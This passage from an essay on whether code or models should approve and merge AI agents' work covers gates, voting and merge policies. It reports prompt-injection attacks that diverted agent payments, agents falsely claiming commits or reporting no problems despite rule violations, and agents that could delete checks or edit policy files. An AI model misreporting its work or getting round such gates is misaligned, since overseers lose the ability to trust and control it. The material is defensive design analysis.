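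An attacker can still manipulate a program's decision through its inputs. If a model fills in the risk field that the program checks, then text that misleads the model also changes the decision. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) limited this risk with a gate that accepts facts only from tool results and the user's own messages. An agent's statement that "the user has approved this transfer" doesn't count. In banking tasks with planted instructions, the gate refused every payment to the attacker's account. In 8 of 288 attacks, though, the agent diverted a payment to someone the customer had paid before, which the policy allowed. The gate also refused a legitimate payment because the account number appeared only in the bill.

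Leaving out facts can be as harmful as accepting false ones. Im tested gates that read a digest of the evidence and found no significant reduction in forbidden changes. In the cases Im traced, the digest had dropped details such as an order's status, so the gates rejected valid requests.

When code decides, an attacker can still deceive the system, but only about the facts that the rule uses. A defender can list those facts and check where each one comes from, but can't list every sentence that might persuade a model.

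### Separating the worker from the approver

An approval adds information only if the approver might notice something the author missed. Khullar and colleagues found that models are lenient towards work they have just done in the same conversation. An agent's approval of its own patch is therefore a weak check, and something else should make the decision.

But that is an argument for a separate approver, which could be a person or a second model. The open-source project zmNinjaNg uses both code and models. According to its *Agent development model*, scripts check every rule that a script can check, and reviews go to an agent that did not write the code. At milestones, different frontier models recheck each other's claims. Models can share blind spots, as Zhao and colleagues argue, so a test suite may catch errors that a second model misses, though it may not if a model also wrote the tests.

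There is a stronger argument for using code to make sure that the separate approval took place. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes voluntary compliance, where an agent consults the policy check and may skip it, from enforced compliance, where no action can execute without passing the check. Anthropic's *hooks as approval gates*, part of a course on its coding tools, gives an example of enforcement. A hook is a script that runs when Claude is about to act. It can block a release until it finds a release manager's recorded approval, which leaves the decision with the release manager.

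### Stated values

Any approval policy favours some kinds of work over others, and the people whose work it governs have a reason to know which, so that they can plan for it or object. They can look this up if the policy is a coded rule. In the online shop, anyone who can read the rule knows that a change of fifty lines or more will go to a person. In the gate built by Yu and colleagues, each rule is stored with the policy sentence it came from. When the gate blocks an agent, it sends the agent that sentence so that the agent can try something the policy allows.

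Rules encode preferences too, and the text of a rule may not reveal them. If the fifty-line limit counts test code, a patch with thorough tests is more likely to face a delay than the same patch without them, so the rule discourages tests even though nobody decided it should. A prompt is also a written rule that a company could publish, so code isn't better just because it can be published.

Published code makes the decision itself, so an outsider can run the fifty-line rule on any patch, discover that it penalises tests and ask for a change. Nobody can work out a decision in advance from a published prompt, because the model's own associations fill in whatever the prompt leaves open. Only people who have access to the code and can read it get this advantage, and publishing a rule also helps anyone who wants to get around it.

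### Bernstein's decision record

The fullest practical argument for letting code decide comes from Bernstein, a tool that runs many coding agents in parallel. Bernstein's *ADR-006* (2026), a design record dated 22 March, records the developers' decision to have code, rather than a model, choose the next task, assign it to an agent, judge whether the work is good enough and decide when to retry.

Bernstein's *Why Deterministic Orchestration* attributes the choice of code to a failure in an earlier project, an entry for the rag_challenge competition. A model named PAPA managed the other agents by keeping their task queues full. PAPA repeatedly stopped working while its session stayed open, and the other agents ran out of tasks. According to the document, 350 lines of instructions in the system prompt did not reliably prevent this. The system completed more than 737 tasks in about 47 hours,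 but only about 3 of the 12 named agents did real work. One agent posted 283 messages and committed no code. Another claimed 40 commits, of which 2 were real.

The project calls these figures an anecdote from a personal sprint and has published no raw data. Its estimates of how many tokens, the units of text that models process, a model manager uses for coordination are also inconsistent. The design record gives tens of thousands, while the later explanation gives tens of millions.

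They rejected the alternative of a manager model that reads status reports, sets priorities, assigns work and decides when the work is done. They gave four reasons: the whole system depends on one unreliable component, every scheduling decision uses tokens, engineers can't reproduce a bad decision, and the manager's context grows with the number of agents and tasks.

Bernstein still calls a model in three places, all optional. One model can break a goal into tasks if the user hasn't supplied a plan. Another can review the quality of finished work after a program has checked facts such as whether the tests pass. This reviewer is off by default, but when it is on, it can send work back to the queue, so a model can take part in gating. For high-stakes changes, such as security code, a different model can check the result independently.

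The developers also list what they gave up. The scheduler can't interpret an ambiguous task, so someone has to clarify it first. It can't revise the plan when an agent discovers that the plan was wrong, although users and agents can add tasks at any time. It also needs tasks with clear acceptance criteria.

PAPA's failure is weaker evidence against model managers than the developers suggest. Bernstein's *ADR-001* (2026) says that the worker agents fell asleep too, and traces the problem to long sessions in which an agent waits for a background process. Bernstein replaced the manager with code and also had every agent stop after one to three tasks. Either change might have solved most of the problem. The developers don't report trying a manager model that starts a fresh session for each decision.

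### When models write the rules

Models now write much of the code, which can include the rules meant to constrain them. Larson's team already uses a model to turn its old prompts into scripts. If a model translates a policy into code incorrectly, the program will enforce that error every time it runs.

Yu and colleagues measured how often this happens in their system, which uses a model to translate each sentence of a written policy into candidate rules. Of 79 candidates for an airline policy, 29 had structural defects, as did 7 of 53 for a retail policy. One retail rule required customers to identify themselves before the agent used any tool, including the tools that identify customers, so no conversation could have started. A larger model made some of the same kinds of mistake.

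A program without a model found these defects by comparing each rule with the list of available tools. It could not detect a rule that worked as written but had the wrong meaning. In a telecoms policy, the sentence "always check that the bill is overdue before sending a payment request" became a ban on requesting payment while a bill was overdue. The researchers caught this by replaying the rule on old conversations, where it would have refused 47 of 49 payment requests in successful runs.

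After these checks, the airline rules cut the share of database changes that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6%, and they did not perform significantly worse than 16 handwritten rules. This suggests a model can write usable rules if something else checks them. The model's mistakes are also easier to catch at this stage, because it writes each rule once and people can inspect the rule before using it.

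Tests need the same care. Birgitta Böckeler's *Maintainability sensors for coding agents* lists a test suite among its coded checks, but notes that AI generated it. In the payment example, if the model that wrote patch C also wrote the tests, those tests might well check only the receipt.

### What rules cannot read

A program can check whether a patch passes its tests, but not whether its explanation is honest or its design will make sense to the next programmer. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the proposed action and the current state of the database provide enough information to decide, and that policies that need legal interpretation or human judgement require something else.

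*From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) argues that code should enforce any policy with a concrete definition, while only a model can apply a fuzzy one, such as a rule against flattering the user. It warns against asking a model to follow a rule that code could enforce, which it calls a "Pretty Please" request.

Larson's security alerts fit this scheme, since a script filters them by severity and a model works out who owns the code. But most approvals mix both kinds of question. A team that wants code to decide everything may replace "is this change safe?" with "is this change under fifty lines?", an easier but different question.

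### Prompt rules against failing tests

Newer models follow stated instructions well, so a sentence in a prompt may work in place of a coded check. In *From prompt rules to failing tests*, the programmer Glenn Gillen tested this over a few hundred sessions with five models from two vendors. The agents worked on a small Python service with one architectural rule, that the code handling web requests must not access the data layer directly. Gillen could state the rule in the project's instruction file, enforce it with a program that checks which parts of the code import which others, or do both.

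Gillen expected to show that agents forget written rules under pressure, but current models were "surprisingly good" at following them. Given the same instruction file, the previous generation of models broke the rule almost every time, and the two vendors' models also responded differently. Sessions that broke the rule still passed every functional test and ended with summaries that reported no problems, so only the import check revealed the violation.

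Gillen advises starting with the written instruction and adding a check for the boundaries that matter. The check gives the same result whichever model or person wrote the code. But it misses connections that the code makes only while running, and an agent with command-line access could delete the check's configuration.

Other evidence is less favourable to instructions. In *Harness-IF*, Huang, Que and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models realistic coding tasks, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models followed between 72.1% and 85.9% of the rules that applied. For rules that went against the models' default behaviour, the range was 66.1% to 78.6%. The exact figures deserve some caution because a model judge contributed to most of the verdicts, and the researchers chose tasks partly because the models performed differently on them. Gillen tested one clear rule, so the larger number of rules in *Harness-IF*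 may explain much of the difference in results.

Following instructions well is also different from judging well. Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, built 40 projects whose instruction files contradicted the existing code. The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and followed the file anyway. Adding one sentence that gave priority to the existing code raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%. A coded check would do no better, because it would also enforce an outdated rule.

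### Which arguments survive better models

The argument from exact execution depends most on models being weak. As error rates fall, longer runs become safe, and a loop in code is then better only because it is cheaper. The argument from persuasion also weakens as models improve, because a more capable model could check the customer's story against the database itself. But it still applied to GPT-5.2, which Reddy and colleagues tested on the same airline tasks. The gates blocked at least one action in 43 of 250 runs, and the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Nobody has replicated this result, and OpenAI has since released stronger models.

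The argument from reproducibility holds up better. Even if a very capable model makes only one bad decision in ten thousand, its engineers have no rule to correct, and their next model may make a different mistake. But a team loses less by giving up reproducibility when errors are rarer.

The argument from separation of duties applies even to capable models. GitHub lets a team require a second person's approval for skilled programmers' work, and a very capable model with a hidden objective would be a worse choice to approve its own work than a clumsy one. But the argument only requires code, or something equally hard to persuade, to ensure that someone else makes the judgement.

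The argument from stated values also holds for a very capable model. Such a model might apply a policy more sensibly than any rule, but the people it governs still couldn't predict its decisions or verify its reasons. That probably matters little for choosing between two adequate patches, but it matters a good deal more for deciding who may change the checkout.

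## When do coded rules merge agents' work better than a model, and when worse?

A program can merge agents' work well if it can recognise which outputs match or which are correct. It can count matching answers when three agents each return a number, and it can test three patches if there is a good test suite, but it can't do either with three strategy memos. Counting also only finds the most common answer, which may be wrong, so a model that reads the agents' reasoning sometimes does better.

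### Majority voting

To take a majority vote, a program converts every answer to a standard form so that "0.5" and "1/2" match, counts how many agents gave each answer, and returns the most common one. It also needs a rule for ties.

The argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes more accurate as the group grows. Suppose three agents answer a yes-or-no question and each is right with probability 0.7. The majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

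0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784

If agents make independent errors and each is right 70% of the time, a majority vote is right 83.7% of the time with five agents and 90.1% with nine. Voting lowers accuracy when each agent is wrong more often than right. If each is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

These gains depend heavily on the agents' errors being independent. Suppose two thirds of the questions are easy and the rest are hard, and each agent has a 90% chance of getting an easy question right and a 30% chance of getting a hard one right. Each agent then averages 70%. A majority of three is right on 97.2% of the easy questions but only 21.6% of the hard ones, or 72.0% overall. Because the agents find the same questions hard, voting adds 2 points instead of the 8.4 it would add if their errors were independent.

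### How many independent votes a panel contains

Real models share errors to a large extent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer for each of 1,000 items. Kohli converted the average correlation between the models' errors, φ, into an effective number of independent votes:

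effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 models and φ = 0.391, this gives 2.18. Adding more similar models could never raise the number above 1/φ, or about 2.6. The panel was right on 72.0% of items, whereas a simulation of independent voters with the same error patterns predicted about 94%. Even when all nine models agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

The best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On two similar datasets, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. But a team can identify the best model only if it has graded examples. The nine models averaged about 67.5% on the first dataset, so voting there beat choosing a model at random, on average.

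Other subjects show the same pattern. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but the models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found that 30 estimates of unfamiliar quantities, drawn from different models, contained about as much information as 1.65 independent ones.

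Using models from different developers may reduce shared errors somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors when they come from the same developer, but also when they are more accurate. The study of estimates found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different ones.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) describes a limit on any method that returns one of the agents' own answers. If all the agents are wrong on a fraction β of questions, no vote or judge can exceed an accuracy of 1 − β. All 67 models tested failed on the same 5.2% of 330 mathematics problems. On programming tasks graded by running the code, the shared failure rate was 7.9%. A synthesis can in principle exceed this limit because it can produce an answer that no agent gave.

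### Weighting the votes

A program can give better models more say. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derived the best weights for models that err independently once the correct answer is fixed. For a question with K options, a model with accuracy x should receive the weight

w = ln((K − 1)x / (1 − x))

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. Their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41, so the strong model always outvotes the other two and the group is right 90% of the time. With equal weights, the group would be right only 79% of the time. If all the models are equally accurate, their weights are equal and majority voting is the best rule.

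Measuring accuracy normally requires known correct answers. Ai and colleagues estimated it instead from how often the models agree, since independent models that are usually right will usually match. They tried this with four models from different developers:

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two replies people prefer | 72.21% | 73.66% | 73.14% |
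| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | 89.32% | 90.37% | 91.02% |
| Which mothers will leave a health information programme | 85.24% | 85.78% | 85.32% |

They also tested a rule that uses the pattern of agreement without estimating accuracy. It compares each answer's votes with the number expected if the other models had answered differently. It also beat majority voting on all three tasks but never beat the weighted vote.

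The weighted vote helped most on knowledge questions where at least two of the four models had chosen the same wrong option. It was right on 24.8% of these, compared with 17.2% for majority voting.

A program that estimates models' accuracy from their agreement can overrate models that share mistakes, because those models also agree with each other. Ai and colleagues tested this risk by voting with eight models, two from each of four families. The weighted votes still beat majority voting by 0.5 to 2.2 points, but they were less accurate than the weighted vote of the four stronger models alone. Kohli similarly found that established weighting methods, even with access to the correct answers, closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters.

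### The first answer to lead by k votes

A panel of fixed size uses as many model calls on an easy question as on a hard one. A program can instead keep calling the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. With k = 3, the vote can end at 3–0, 4–1, 5–2 and so on.

Suppose each vote is independent, right with probability p, and otherwise goes to a single rival answer. Any sequence of votes that the right answer wins has a mirror image that the rival wins. The winning sequence contains k more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely as its mirror image. The right answer therefore wins with probability

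1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If p = 0.7, the right answer wins 84.5% of the time with a lead of k = 2 and 92.7% with k = 3. The k = 3 rule needs 6.4 votes on average, while a fixed panel of seven is right only 87.4% of the time. But if p = 0.4, the right answer wins only 23% of the time with a lead of three, and even less often with a larger lead.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Their system solved the 20-disk puzzle, whose shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. Each call gave a small model, GPT-4.1-mini, the general strategy, the current arrangement and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting arrangement.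 A program discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, since these often came from confused reasoning, and chose among the rest with k = 3.

If the model errs once in a thousand moves, it has practically no chance of completing a million moves on its own. With a required lead of three votes, the formula gives about one error in a billion moves and a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. This weakens the argument that only code can execute a long process exactly, although code counted every vote.

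The conditions were unusually favourable to voting by code. Given the strategy, each step had one right answer, which the model nearly always found, and a program could match right answers exactly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary program can also solve the puzzle. Some errors were still shared. One step needed 18 rounds of voting, and the first two votes on a step were both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Discarding badly formatted responses left fewer shared errors than trying to repair those responses.

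### Test results and text merges

Tests can let a program choose a correct output even when only one agent produced it. If three agents each independently write a correct patch with probability 0.7, at least one patch is correct with probability 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973. A perfect test suite would always find a correct patch if there was one, while a majority of the three patches is correct with probability 0.784.

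Real tests miss errors. Suppose every correct patch passes, but so do 20% of the wrong ones. If the program picks at random among the patches that pass, it picks a correct one with probability 0.908. That probability falls to 0.821 if half of the wrong patches pass, and to 0.7 if they all pass, which is the same as picking without tests. The online shop's tests miss the error in patch C because they check only the receipt.

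Voting and selection both discard work, which is wasteful when agents have edited different parts of the same program. Version-control tools such as Git can keep compatible edits by using a three-way text merge, which compares two agents' versions with the version they both started from, one region at a time. If only one agent changed a region, the tool takes that change. If both made the same change, the tool applies it once. If their changes differ, it reports a conflict and leaves the choice to a person or another program. The tool can merge a third agent's version with the result in the same way.

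A text-based merge tool combines agents' work with deterministic code, but it compares only the text and does not check what the program does. Suppose one agent renames a shop's function for charging a card, and another adds a call to the old name in a different file. The tool merges the changes without reporting a conflict, and the checkout fails. The tool can also report a conflict between compatible changes, such as two new entries at the same place in a list. A model can often recognise that both entries belong, and tests can catch the broken function call, so the merge tool, the model and the tests complement one another.

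### Correct answers in the minority

A majority vote cannot select a correct answer that most agents missed, so voting did not select some of the available correct answers in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

*Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared voting with a model judge on the same 81,390 stored sets of eight answers to difficult multiple-choice questions, each answer with its reasoning. Majority voting was right 63.8% of the time, and the judge's first choice was right 69.0%.

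The best results came from combining code with a model's judgement. A model judge ranked the answers, and a program then made the decision by weighting each answer according to its rank and adding up the weights for each option. This was right 70.8% to 71.0% of the time, because the program could use both the number of agents behind an option and the judge's view of their reasoning.

The judge's advantage over voting depended on how often the agents were right. When between 12.5% and 62.5% of a model's attempts at a question were correct, the judge beat voting by 7.9 points. When more than 62.5% but not all were correct, the judge did 3.2 points worse than voting because it sometimes overruled a correct majority. When very few attempts were correct, the judge tended to rank wrong answers above right ones, but it still beat voting where correct answers were rarest because voting did so badly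 there.

The judge's advantage also depended on the number of candidates. It beat voting by 13.5 points with two candidates, but there was no clear difference with 14 or more. A judge therefore has most to add when an orchestrator merges the work of two or three agents. However, the prompts steered successive attempts towards different answer options, which may have exaggerated the judge's advantage by making wrong answers more common than in ordinary use.

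Voting seems to help even less when agents take many steps before answering. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that voting across repeated runs of the same agent added at most two percentage points. An early mistake can commit a run to a wrong path, and if the agent tends to repeat that mistake, the runs agree on a wrong answer. Agreement was more useful for separating answers that a system could trust from those that needed more attention. *Optimizing Sequential Multi-Step Tasks with Parallel LLM Agents* (2025) ran several teams of agents on the same task and gave their logs to a model, which produced the final answer. The model often did better than voting and never did worse, but it failed on some tasks that at least one team had solved.

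### Debate before the vote

Agents can also read one another's answers and revise their own before a program counts the votes. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, measured how much this discussion improves accuracy. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, either voting at once or debating for two, three or five rounds first. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1% accuracy, immediate voting 76.9%, and the best form of debate 73.8%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 72.4% and 69.9%. Debate did slightly better than voting on some benchmarks and much worse on others. On arithmetic, the Qwen agents were right 99% of the time when they voted immediately and 76% after two rounds in which each agent read all the others' answers.

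Choi and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. In their model, each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks an answer with probability proportional to that weight. It then increases the weight of each answer its neighbours gave. If the neighbours are as likely to be right as the agent is, the share of weight on the correct answer stays the same on average, though any one debate may move a group towards or away from that answer.

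This model leaves out the main reason to hold a debate, that an agent might notice a flaw in an argument. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the model with other researchers' proof that debate can beat a majority vote under certain conditions. The measured gains are small, though. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a weighted vote after debate scored 54.04% on a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 52.53% for a simple majority of independent agents. If the test was the common 198-question version, the difference is three questions.

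Ji and colleagues found a similarly small gain on 2,450 medical questions. Five agents that voted independently were right 41.1% of the time. When they read each other's evidence and revised their answers before a judge chose, they were right 42.2% of the time but used more than twice as many tokens. When the most common first answer was wrong and a less common one was right, the system still reported the common wrong answer after the discussion in 73% of cases.

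### Outputs with nothing to count

Voting works only when some agents give matching answers. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025), 20 voters chose among more than 100 possible diseases in 1,500 clinical cases, and their vote beat the best single model by only 1.8 points. Votes spread out when there are many possible answers, and patches or essays have no fixed list of answers. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that a model could decide which outputs are equivalent before a program counts them, but the model's judgement would then partly determine which output wins.

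*When Agents Disagree* (Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev, 2026) compared ways of merging open-ended work on 42 tasks, six from each of seven categories: coding, creative writing, ethics and policy, mathematics and logic, reasoning, science, and summarisation. The researchers tested five combinations of team and merging method on every task, for 210 runs. Three judge models compared each result with a single response from Claude Opus, and the researchers corrected for differences between the judges. A win rate of 0.5 means the judges rated the result as good as the single response.

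| Team | Merging method | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku | Judges select | 0.929 | 0.726 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judges select | 0.810 | 0.611 |
| Three copies of Opus | Judges select | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agents vote | 0.496 | 0.506 |
| Opus, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro | A model synthesises | 0.179 | 0.312 |

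Selection did far better than synthesis for the team of three strong models, and the original judges ranked it higher on all 42 tasks. Maryanskyy and colleagues argue that synthesis blends an excellent response with weaker ones, which can make the result incoherent, while selection keeps the excellent response intact.

The original win rates probably overstate the benefit of selection, because the same three models that chose the winning response also scored it. When other models did the scoring, selection's lead over the single response fell from 31 points to 11. The independent figures come from only two judges. The researchers left a third out of the main estimate because it scored 99.6% of its comparisons as ties.

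The original judges also agreed little on which tasks the strong team with judge selection had won. Their agreement averaged 0.095, on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. All three preferred that combination to the single response overall, with win rates of 0.958 from Claude Sonnet, 0.756 from GPT-5-mini and 0.595 from DeepSeek. The study collected no human ratings, so it measures what models prefer.

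The voting result provides little evidence about coded merges, because models made the judgements. No answers matched, so each of the three agents read all the candidates and picked the best, and the program counted those picks and broke ties at random. If each agent had picked its own response, the vote would have been a three-way tie with a random winner. The comparison is therefore between two kinds of model panel, one of outside judges and the other of the agents themselves.

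Two choices also limit the comparison with synthesis. Claude Sonnet wrote each synthesis in a single round, although the candidates came from larger models, and a stronger model or several rounds of revision might do better. Sonnet was also one of the judges, and even under its judging the syntheses had a win rate of only 0.234. The single response always came from Opus, so if another model on the team was better at these tasks, part of selection's advantage may come simply from having that model on the team. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) tries to improve synthesis by training a model to compare and combine candidate solutions, because majority voting misses correct answers in the minority.

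### How good the selector must be

A team of different models usually produces some responses that are worse than the best model's and some that are better. Whether the team is worth using depends on how well something can tell them apart. Maryanskyy and colleagues express this with three quantities:

- B is the average quality of the best single model.
- M is the average quality of all the team's candidates, which a random choice would achieve.
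- O is the average quality of the best candidate on each task, which a perfect choice would achieve.

Let s be the share of the distance from M to O that the selector covers, so that s = 0 is a random choice and s = 1 is a perfect one. The quality of the chosen output is then

Q = M + s(O − M)

The team beats the best single model when Q is greater than B. Setting Q equal to B and solving for s gives the threshold:

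s* = (B − M) / (O − M)

If the best model averages 0.70, the candidates average 0.60, and the best candidate on each task averages 0.85, then s* = 0.10 / 0.25 = 0.4. A selector that closes less than 40% of the gap between 0.60 and 0.85 makes the team perform worse than the best model alone.

The formula applies to coded selectors as well as model judges. A thorough test suite might reach a high s for patches, while a rule that picks the shortest essay might stay close to 0. A value measured on mathematics problems is a poor guide to the value for patches, because s depends on the team and the tasks as well as the selector. An engineer therefore has to measure it on the work in question.

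Maryanskyy and colleagues also assume that copies of one model offer nothing to select from, as they found with Opus. That seems too strong as a general rule. In experiments by Ji and colleagues, selecting among repeated attempts by one model did help, though the prompts encouraged those attempts to differ.

### What a voting rule favours

A vote-counting program can treat every agent equally and still favour one outcome. Suppose the shop accepts a patch only if it is both well tested and safe, and three reviewers give these opinions:

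| | Well tested? | Safe? | Accept? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's votes are inconsistent even though each reviewer's votes are consistent. The program accepts the patch if it counts votes on the two premises and then applies the shop's rule, but rejects it if it counts votes on the conclusion. Legal scholars discovered this problem in courts with several judges and named it the doctrinal paradox.

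When acceptance requires every premise, voting on each premise is always at least as lenient as voting on the conclusion. Any majority that accepts the patch also agrees with both premises, but majority support for each premise does not guarantee a majority for accepting the patch. An engineer who chooses between the two procedures is therefore choosing, perhaps without realising it, between more false passes and more false blocks. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) points out that voting only on the conclusion also leaves the group without a collective view on the premises. The shop would reject the patch but could not tell its author which requirement the majority thought it had failed.

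The paradox can be common. Suppose three reviewers each say yes to each of two questions with probability 0.7, independently. The two procedures then disagree on 13% of patches. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, proved that as the group grows, the paradox can fade away or remain common, depending on how the voters tend to judge. In this example it becomes more common. In a large group, about 70% of reviewers will say yes to each question, but only about 49% will say yes to both, so a majority will usually reject the patch. If the probability of each yes is 0.8 instead, about 64% will say yes to both, so a majority will accept the patch and the disagreement disappears in large groups.

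The rules that Liu and Xia study also set how many votes each question needs and what happens in a tie. If two reviewers disagree about whether a patch is safe, counting the tie as a yes lets the patch through, and counting it as a no blocks the patch. Either choice favors one side, the shop's customers or the programmer waiting to release the patch.

Tie-breaks can decide a large share of merges. Suppose three agents are each right half the time, independently, and their wrong answers never match. At least two agree on the right answer in half of the cases. In the rest, all three answers differ and the tie-break picks the winner. Taking the first answer to arrive favours fast models, and taking the shortest favours brief ones. Kohli broke ties with a hash, a fixed calculation that turns the votes and the item's number into an arbitrary but repeatable choice. This favours no model, but it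 also ignores quality. Choosing arbitrarily would make the group right 62.5% of the time, and a perfect judge of the tied answers would raise that to 87.5%. The shop could therefore let code count the votes and ask a model only when there is a tie.

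## How does a gate work when the model only proposes?

Suppose the online shop's merge step has picked patch A, which blocks a second charge with the same order number. A gate written in code then decides whether patch A may enter the main branch. The agent that wrote the patch can only propose it, and the gate ignores anything the agent claims about it.

### From proposal to merge

The agent submits a proposal made of typed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value. For patch A, the fields might be the task number, the target branch and the commit, which is a saved version of the code with a unique identifier. A program rejects the proposal if a field is missing, unknown or holds the wrong kind of value. The proposal has no field for "tests passed", because the agent shouldn't report that itself. The agent can attach an explanation for human readers, but the gate doesn't use it.

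A machine called a runner then fetches the exact commit, lists the files that differ from the main branch, counts the changed lines and runs the tests. It stores the results under the commit's identifier, so that nobody mistakes an earlier version's results for the current ones. The runner is only useful here if the agent can't change its settings or results.

Next, the gate reads the policy from the main branch, records its version and applies it to the facts. The patch can pass, go back to the agent or go to a person. Under the shop's original rule, every patch that didn't pass went to a person. Returning a patch that fails a test to the agent makes more sense, because the agent can usually act on the error message and a person has nothing to decide yet.

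If the patch passes, a separate account merges it. Only that account can change the main branch, while the agent's account can save work to other branches. If the agent used the same account, it could merge its own patches, and it would be hard to tell later who had merged what.

In outline, the gate looks like this:

```
gate(text):
    proposal = parse(text)
    if proposal is malformed:
        record(text, "return", "wrong format")
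        stop

    policy = load_policy(branch = "main")
    facts  = runner.results_for(proposal.commit)

    if policy is unreadable or a required fact is missing:
        outcome = "escalate"
    else if facts.tests = "failed":
        outcome = "return"
    else if facts.tests = "passed" and facts.lines_changed < 50:
        outcome = "pass"
    else:
        outcome = "escalate"

    record(proposal, facts, policy.version, outcome)
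    if outcome = "pass":
        merger.merge(proposal.commit)
```

In a real system, the comparisons in the middle would come from the policy file. Patch A changes about a dozen lines, so it merges if its tests pass. Patch B changes two hundred, so it goes to a person.

The program writes the decision record before it merges a change. If the database is down, the program stops, so no change enters the main branch without a record. After attempting the merge, the merger adds to the record whether it succeeded. The merger must also refuse to merge if the agent has saved a newer version since the tests ran, because the decision applies only to the commit that the runner tested.

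### When a fact is missing

A rule that says "pass unless a test failed" admits a patch whose tests never ran. "Pass only if the tests passed" does not. The difference matters whenever a service breaks, so a gate has to treat "unknown" as a third value alongside true and false. The shop might choose these defaults:

| What goes wrong | What the gate does |
|---|---|
| The test runner crashes or takes too long | Tries again, then escalates |
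| The runner reports no tests at all | Escalates |
| Someone has broken the policy file | Passes nothing until a person repairs it |
| The database for decision records is down | Merges nothing |
| The gate itself is down | Reports no result, so GitHub blocks the merge if the gate is a required check |

A gate fails closed if it blocks when it can't decide, and fails open if it lets things through. GitLab's *Merge request approval policies* describes a gate that fails closed. A policy can require extra approvals when a security scanner finds a problem. If a project hasn't set up the scanner, GitLab can't evaluate the policy, so it requires the approvals. *Policy engine*, the documentation of a small open-source project, describes a stricter gate that denies every action when the service that evaluates its policies is unreachable.

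If a gate fails closed, work stops when a service it depends on breaks. If the shop's runner is down for an hour and the gate escalates every patch at once, reviewers will face a queue of patches that only needed a working runner. It is usually better for the gate to wait and retry, then escalate after a deadline. A gate can reasonably fail open when a mistake does little harm and is easy to undo, as with an agent that adds symbols to chat messages, but not when it guards a checkout.

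A policy also needs a default for proposals that match no rule. In *Approval policies*, from another small open-source project, a matching rule approves or rejects a request automatically, and a request that matches none waits for a person.

### Claude Approvals

Anthropic released a gate of this kind in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Ship* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three agents for GitHub pull requests. Code Review looks for problems, and PR Steward fixes them but is not meant to approve or merge anything. Claude Approvals, which is in public beta, applies a policy file that the team keeps in its repository.

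Each rule in the file lists some paths and a verdict, which sets whether Claude approves, comments or blocks and how many people must approve. Anthropic calls this number the number of seats. A check on the pull request then shows what is missing, such as the second approval when only one of two people has approved.

When several rules match, the strictest applies. Suppose one of the shop's rules gives every file one seat and lets Claude approve, and another gives the payments folder two seats and lets Claude only comment. Patch A changes a file in the payments folder, so it needs two people, whatever else it changes. *Claude Ship* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that Claude does not approve changes to files that no rule covers.

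Some gates instead apply the first matching rule, like the one described in *Approval policy reference*, which documents a small open-source orchestrator. The order of the rules then matters, which it doesn't when a gate applies the strictest matching rule. If the shop's general rule came first, the payments rule would never take effect.

Approvals reads the policy from the default branch, usually main, not from the pull request. If an agent's pull request edits the policy file to let Claude approve payment code, the old policy still applies to that pull request.

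A rule can also have a condition. Some conditions use facts, such as the number of changed lines, the author or the target branch. Others use a classifier, a model that answers a question about the change, such as how risky it is. Conditions can't use test results, so Anthropic tells teams to keep the tests as a separate required check in GitHub. A change must then pass both the policy and the tests. But the policy can't adjust its review requirements based on a test result, for instance by requiring one reviewer instead of two when an optional bank simulation succeeds.

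### Classifiers that add or remove reviewers

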